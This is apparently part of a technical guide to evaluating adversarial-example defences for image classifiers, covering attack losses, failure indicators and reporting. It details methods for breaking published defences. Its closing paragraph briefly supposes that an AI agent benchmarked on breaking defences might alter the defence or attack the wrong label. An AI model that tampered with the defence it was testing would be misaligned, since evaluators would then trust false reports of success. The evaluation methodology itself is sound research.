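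Even the narrower claim needs to be tested against a wider range of attacks than PGD on the raw encoder. An attacker who does not know about CSR may still expect a website to resize, compress or crop an uploaded image, and may compute a perturbation that survives these changes. Such a perturbation could also survive random noise and blurring. The attack might then closely resemble an adaptive one, even though the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

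## How to evaluate a self-supervised defence

An evaluator should first check whether the system computes the self-supervised loss when it classifies an image. A simple way is to delete that computation and rerun the test set. If every prediction stays the same, the loss mattered only during training, and the evaluator has an ordinary fixed network to attack. If some predictions change, the loss is part of the defence and the attack has to account for it.

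### When the loss served only in training

When the network is fixed, the attacker uses exact gradients to maximise the classification loss of the final classifier and has no reason to keep the self-supervised loss low.

In *C-LEAD*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025) used a contrastive loss in this way. They made PGD and Carlini-Wagner perturbations of each training image and trained an encoder to give the perturbed copies nearly the same features as the original. They then froze the encoder and trained one linear layer on its features to predict the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255.

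| Network | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 18.38 | 12.60 | 9.80 |
| ResNet-18, C-LEAD | 25.78 | 31.27 | 21.55 |
| ResNet-34, ordinary training | 19.70 | 14.29 | 17.62 |
| ResNet-34, C-LEAD | 53.23 | 61.01 | 58.66 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 18.47 | 15.59 | 16.40 |
| ResNet-50, C-LEAD | 55.28 | 68.67 | 59.85 |

There are two reasons to doubt the PGD results. PGD left the ordinary networks with 12% to 16% accuracy, but a well-run PGD attack at this budget usually reduces an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero. On all three C-LEAD networks, PGD also lowered accuracy less than FGSM, which takes only one step. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the networks had not seen FGSM in training. That may explain why FGSM worked well, but PGD could have found the same perturbations, since they lie within its budget.

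The ResNet-50's robust accuracy is therefore at most 55.28%, but Ghosh and colleagues use the 68.67% figure to rank C-LEAD above other methods under PGD. One of those methods, ROC1, scores 67.59% under FGSM and 66.76% under PGD. Its lowest listed score is 11 points higher than C-LEAD's, although the comparison has no Carlini-Wagner result for ROC1. Running AutoAttack on the released code would probably settle the ranking in a few hours.

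Self-supervised training might also make a network more robust as a side effect. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tests this by attacking seven publicly available self-supervised encoders and one supervised network, all ResNet-50s. Some of the attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image, while "universal" attacks add one fixed pattern to every image. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent, averaged over the attacks.

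| Encoder | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 40.5 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 |

Three of the seven self-supervised models score below the supervised network on ImageNet, although Çağatan and colleagues conclude that the self-supervised models are consistently more robust there. SimCLR can count as more robust only because it starts from a lower clean accuracy and loses a slightly smaller share of it. The self-supervised advantage also narrowed when the team fine-tuned the encoders for other classification tasks, and mostly disappeared in segmentation and object detection.

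The averages make all eight networks look more robust than they are. MoCoV3 scored about 34% under the per-image attacks and 48% under the universal ones. The lower figure is the relevant one, because an attacker who can compute a perturbation for each image has no reason to use a universal one. Even that figure is an average over several attacks, so it overstates accuracy under the strongest of them. The study is useful for comparing encoders under the same conditions, but it does not measure their robust accuracy.

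### Write down the decision rule

If the system does use the loss at test time, the evaluator should write its whole output as one function. Take a defence that purifies only suspicious images, as the gated defences for CLIP do. With $S$ for the score, $t$ for the threshold and $P$ for the purifier, its prediction is

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_k F(x)_k & \text{if } S(x) \le t, \\ \arg\max_k F(P(x))_k & \text{if } S(x) > t. \end{cases}$$

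The attacker can succeed in either branch, with an image that passes the gate and gets a wrong label or one that triggers a repair and gets a wrong label afterwards. The evaluator can attack each branch separately and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail. For a pure detector or a pure purifier, the rule reduces to one of the two goals set out earlier.

The rule should cover everything that can affect the answer, including the number of augmented views, the choice of repair budget, any random draws and the other images in the batch. The code is the best source for this. Tramèr and colleagues found that knowing what an implementation does was often more useful than understanding its theory. One of the thirteen defences they examined, by Pang and others, had a complicated training loss and many proofs, but at test time it computed a feature vector $g(x)$ and picked the class whose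 fixed target vector $\mu_i$ was closest. The designers had attacked it through the cross-entropy loss, which works badly on this network's extreme scores. Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised $\|g(x) - \mu_i\|_2^2$ for each class $i$ in turn, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5%.

The evaluator also has to decide what the attacker may know. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random crops chosen anew for each image meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the output fails the second, because an attacker can work it out by comparing observed outputs with expected ones.

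### Build a loss that matches the failure

The attack needs a loss that is high exactly when the defence fails. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Many of the evaluations they examined used inconsistent losses, so even a perfect optimiser could have maximised the loss without fooling the defence.

Their attack on the defence by Yin and others, one of the few that stayed partly robust, shows how to repair such a loss. In one version of the defence, each class $i$ has a detector with score $h_i(x)$. The system predicts the class with the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. The defence's designers had tested it with an attack that maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, $\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$. Suppose the correct class scores 3 and the best wrong class scores 1. A perturbation that raises every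 score by 5 increases this loss from 1 to 6, but the prediction is still correct and the system is less likely to reject the image.

Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class $t$ and maximised

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x') & \text{if this difference is below } \kappa, \\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small margin. The attack first makes $t$ the winning class and then raises its score until the system accepts the image. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. Targeting each class in turn costs nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10, but each one has a simpler objective than an untargeted attack.

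A detector by Roth and others needed a different change. It resembles the self-supervised detectors because its score needs no correct label. The system adds random noise to an image and checks whether the predicted class keeps its lead over the others. With $m_i(x)$ for the lead of the predicted class over class $i$, in raw class scores, the detector computes

$$S_i(x) = m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\,[\,m_i(x+\eta)\,]$$

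and rejects the image if any $S_i$ exceeds its threshold. The designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show why ordinary attacks set it off.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | $S_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |

PGD makes the network far more confident than it is on clean images, and noise removes much of that confidence. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. Roth and others also tried PGD with EoT, which makes the network keep the wrong label when noise is added. But that attack still raised the wrong label's lead over the other labels as high as it could, so the detector caught most of the adversarial examples.

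An attacker needs an image with an ordinary lead and ordinary stability. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image $x_t$ from another class and matched its class scores $z$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|z(x+\delta) - z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. Averaging over the noise with EoT helped only when the objective was right, and adding it to this objective reduced detection to zero.

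Matching another image's scores may not work against a detector built around an adversarially trained classifier. Tramèr and colleagues note that such matching is hard in these networks, and they leave the combination of detector and adversarial training as an open problem. The reverse attack defence and the most robust version of BEYOND both use such classifiers, so an evaluator should not rely on score matching alone against them.

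### Optimise it, simplest attack first

Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences from leading conferences. The designers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues broke them without new techniques. The table lists five of the faults they found. Accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where the budget is 0.01.

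| Defence | Fault in the original attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup inference | Averaged finished perturbations instead of gradients | 57 | 43.9 |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | Ignored randomness when computing gradients | 50 | 32 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | Followed the gradients of a very jagged loss | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Error-correcting codes | Used numerically unstable gradients | 57 | Below 5 |
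| Ensemble diversity | Stopped after ten steps | 48.4 | 0 |

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" mainly advises keeping the attack simple, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack fails. The attack should resemble plain gradient descent on the whole defence, with extra terms added only when something simpler has failed. It should include any purification steps but can leave out steps that only spoil the gradient. For example, the paper's attack on a defence that uses error-correcting codes removes a squashing function and a logarithm before computing gradients.

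A complicated defence often depends on one part. A classifier by Li and others scored each class by summing four terms, including a reconstruction error. Only one term differed much between classes, and attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5%.

Designers who combine their defence with adversarial training should train against their best attack. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net used an attack that did not average over the defence's randomness, and it was less robust than the same network with ordinary adversarial training, which scores above 40%.

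Tramèr and colleagues don't treat these themes as strict rules. They broke EMPIR, which takes a majority vote of three networks, by attacking the average of the networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, since two networks can outvote the third no matter how confident it is, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

For defences that optimise at test time, Croce and colleagues recommend this sequence of attacks:

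1. Attack the static model, and perhaps other public models, and transfer the perturbations. Include perturbations that raised the loss without changing the label.
2. Run black-box attacks on the defended and static models to see whether the defence adds anything.
3. Run Auto-PGD on the full defence with several losses and restarts.
4. If the gradients fail, add BPDA and try more than one stand-in for the purifier.
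5. If the defence is random, average with EoT or fix the seed at each attack step.
6. Design an attack for this particular defence, and expect it to do better than the generic ones.

The last item takes most of the work, even though the attacks in their study combined only techniques from earlier research.

### Checks that expose a failed attack

An attack that finds no adversarial examples may have failed for reasons unrelated to the defence. Carlini and colleagues list results that should never occur if an attack is working properly. They stress that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that following it blindly is likely to do harm.

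**More steps should not make an attack weaker**, because it can keep the best point it has found. The evaluator should double the number of iterations until the result stops changing, but even then a different attack can lower accuracy further. For ensemble diversity, Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy from 48% to 26% by tripling the step size, then to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. More steps than that made no difference, but three restarts lowered accuracy to 7%, and a different kind of attack eventually brought it to zero.

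**Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones.** If FGSM does more damage than PGD, as it did on C-LEAD and SOAP, PGD is probably following a poor gradient or overfitting its perturbations to a different model.

**An unlimited budget should bring accuracy to zero.** With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. A deterministic classifier gives them all the same label, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most about 10%. Verma and Swami measured nearly 40% at this budget for their defence, which uses error-correcting codes. They took the fall in accuracy as evidence that their gradients were sound, but accuracy should have fallen much further. Plotting accuracy against the budget makes such mistakes easy to see.

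**An adaptive attack should be no weaker than a generic one.** The joint-loss attacks on purifiers were weaker. It is also suspicious if the two attacks perform about equally well. Tramèr and colleagues saw a warning sign in the adaptive attack on mixup inference, which did only about as well as the generic one on an adversarially trained model.

**Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones.** A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, plus the gradient. If an attack that uses only scores or labels succeeds where PGD fails, the gradient is misleading. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, because two attacks can have the same average success rate even if only the black-box attack works on many of the images. Passing this check is weak evidence that a randomized purifier is robust, because randomness disrupts most black-box attacks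 too.

Random noise is a useful black-box attack because it is hard to implement incorrectly. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. On Li and others' classifier, a few thousand were enough to cut accuracy on handwritten digits below 50%. This happened because the classifier's random sampling made it misclassify even an unperturbed image 5% to 10% of the time.

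An attack can pass every check and still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the published evaluation of the detector by Roth and colleagues, yet their own score-matching attack defeated the detector completely.

### Looking inside the search

The checks above use only the final accuracies. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposed six measurements that a program can take while the attack runs.

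| Warning sign | Measurement | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation gives an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, over 100 very close points | EoT |
| Silent success | The search passes through an adversarial example but ends on a harmless point | Keep the best point |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total change in the best loss | More steps or a new step size |
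| Failed transfer | The perturbation fools the attacked model but not the defended one | Attack the full defence |
| Unreachable error | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The evaluator takes the first two measurements on a few images before running the full attack, since a bad gradient would make the rest pointless. The evaluator takes the next three after the attack, and runs the unlimited-budget test last, on attacks that still fail.

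Silent success is a common programming error in which an attack returns the last point of its search even if an earlier one fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used libraries. With this error, running an attack for more steps can make it look weaker.

The indicators were tested on defences with known faults, using 100 images for each. A defence that applies JPEG compression kept 74% accuracy under attacks computed without the compression step. The indicator for failed transfer fired on 78% of the images, and a repaired attack reduced accuracy to 1%. For k-Winners-Take-All, the repairs reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%, but two indicators were still active, which suggests that a better attack could have reduced accuracy further.

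In SOAP's published PGD test, the perturbations fooled the static model but not the defence on just over half of the images. The failed-transfer indicator would have fired on all of those images. It would also fire for a purifier that worked, so it reveals a transfer attack but doesn't show that the defence is weak. The gradient indicator would probably have missed SOAP's signed steps, because their gradient is misleading but is neither zero nor an error.

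The unlimited-budget test is also hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with an unlimited budget on six supposedly robust models, and it failed on at least two of ten images for each model. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. These failures are a good reason to try other losses, but an attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still find adversarial examples within 8/255 of it.

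### Planting an adversarial example

All these signs are indirect. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly, on a copy of the defence that they have deliberately weakened. For each test image, they do the following:

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget and others on its edge.
2. Compute the network's features for both groups.
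3. Train a new two-class linear layer to separate the groups perfectly, and attach it to the unchanged network. If no such layer exists, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack, starting from the clean image, and record whether it changes the label.

Every point on the edge is now an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none has missed examples known to exist. Zimmermann and colleagues pass an attack if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. They also run a random search with about as many queries. If that does nearly as well, the test is too easy to be informative. They advise starting with the hardest settings, in which the new decision boundary lies very close to the planted points, and relaxing them until the attack succeeds on almost every image. If no setting allows this, the attack fails the test.

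Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original attacks on thirteen published defences that better attacks could break. The attacks on eleven of the defences failed the test. One of these defences, by Sarkar and others, had not yet been broken, and its original attack found the planted examples for only 4% of the images. The low rate led them to an error in the evaluation code, which let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed the error and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

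Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the attack must find a planted point, and the detector accepts all of them. An attack that ignores the detector can pass this version if the detector seldom rejects anything near the image. In the inverted version, the attack must find a planted point that the detector rejects. To pass both, an attack must account for the detector. The original attack on Yang and others' detector scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A feature-matching attack scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

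The natural way to adapt the test to a purifier is to keep the purifier in place and train the new layer on the features of purified images. If purification makes the edge points indistinguishable from the inner ones, the evaluator will have to skip many images or plant the adversarial examples in another way. Zimmermann and colleagues expect designers of unusual defences to write their own version of the test.

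The test missed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack moved images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test didn't reveal this error because the modified network makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other, random search found the planted examples more than 75% of the time. Four of the attacks that had broken defences also failed the test. A failed test means that the attack could be better, even if it has already removed most of the defence's robustness.

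### What to report

The most important comparison for a defence's robust accuracy is with the static model's robust accuracy, measured on the same images with the strongest attack available. Without this comparison, readers can't tell how much robustness the defence adds. If the designers also changed the training, a further comparison shows how much of the gain comes from that change. Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's random masking and reconstruction and found that the network alone kept about 10% accuracy at 8/255, so part of the robustness came from training on reconstructed images.

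Robust accuracy should count an image as correct only if the defence classifies it correctly under every attack, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. If one attack leaves 60% accuracy and another leaves 65%, this worst-case accuracy could be anything from 25% to 60%, depending on how many images both attacks fool.

Successful attacks on a randomised defence need to be counted carefully, because with enough attempts a few perturbations will succeed by luck. Picking those out afterwards makes the defence look weaker than it is against a single attempt. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the best perturbation for each image on one set of random runs, then measure its success on new runs. The evaluator should also report whether the attacker gets one attempt or several, how many runs EoT averaged over, and what happens when the seed is fixed.

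Readers also need to know the clean accuracy, the perturbation norm and budget, the number of test images, and the attack's step size, iterations and restarts. When accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 5 for 100. For a detector, readers need a curve of detection rate against false positive rate, not just the result at one threshold.

Readers can better judge whether the evaluator cut the attack short if the evaluation also reports the defence's computation relative to its static model and the attack's total computation.

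Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release their code and exact trained models, along with a one-line command that runs the complete defence on an image. When Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated a group of defences, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them. Releasing the perturbed images as well would let anyone confirm a successful attack without repeating it.

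### How much a program can do

AutoAttack automates the choice of step size and loss for a fixed network, and tests by Pintor and colleagues show why it needs more than one loss. They ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with AutoAttack's scale-independent loss. On defensive distillation, cross-entropy left 99% accuracy and the scale-independent loss left 0%. On one of the detectors in Hu and others' defence, cross-entropy left 3% and the scale-independent loss left 68%. Counting a success by either loss avoids overestimating robustness in both cases. On k-Winners-Take-All, though, both losses left around 30% accuracy, well above the 9% that a repaired attack reached, because neither attack averaged over the jagged loss.

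RobustBench, a public ranking that runs AutoAttack on submitted models, excludes models with zero gradients, randomised models and models that optimise at test time. This rules out SOAP, the reverse attack and diffusion purifiers. The exclusions are sensible for a ranking, since AutoAttack's figure for such a system could be badly wrong, but they mean that the defences that most need an adaptive attack don't get one from RobustBench. RobustBench also flags a result as doubtful if the black-box part of AutoAttack beats the gradient-based parts.

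In 2021, Yao and others introduced Adaptive AutoAttack, which searches over attacks, parameters and objective functions for a combination that suits the given defence. Pintor and colleagues report that it beats AutoAttack by some margin but takes much more computation. They object that such searches try attacks without finding out why one failed. Such a search is also limited to the components its designers supplied, which may not include the objective needed to attack a new purifier or detector.

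Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". To build their own attacks, they read a defence's code, identified which part mattered and wrote a new loss, which no fixed search does. AI agents that read and write code may be able to do some of this work. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others, tests whether such agents can break published defences by themselves.

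An agent's successes are much easier to trust than its failures. To check a success, the evaluator runs the perturbed images through an untouched copy of the defence, with new random draws, and confirms that the images are within the perturbation budget and that the defence misclassifies them. This also catches an agent that has changed the defence or attacked the wrong label. If the agent finds nothing, the evaluator can plant adversarial examples and check whether the agent finds them.
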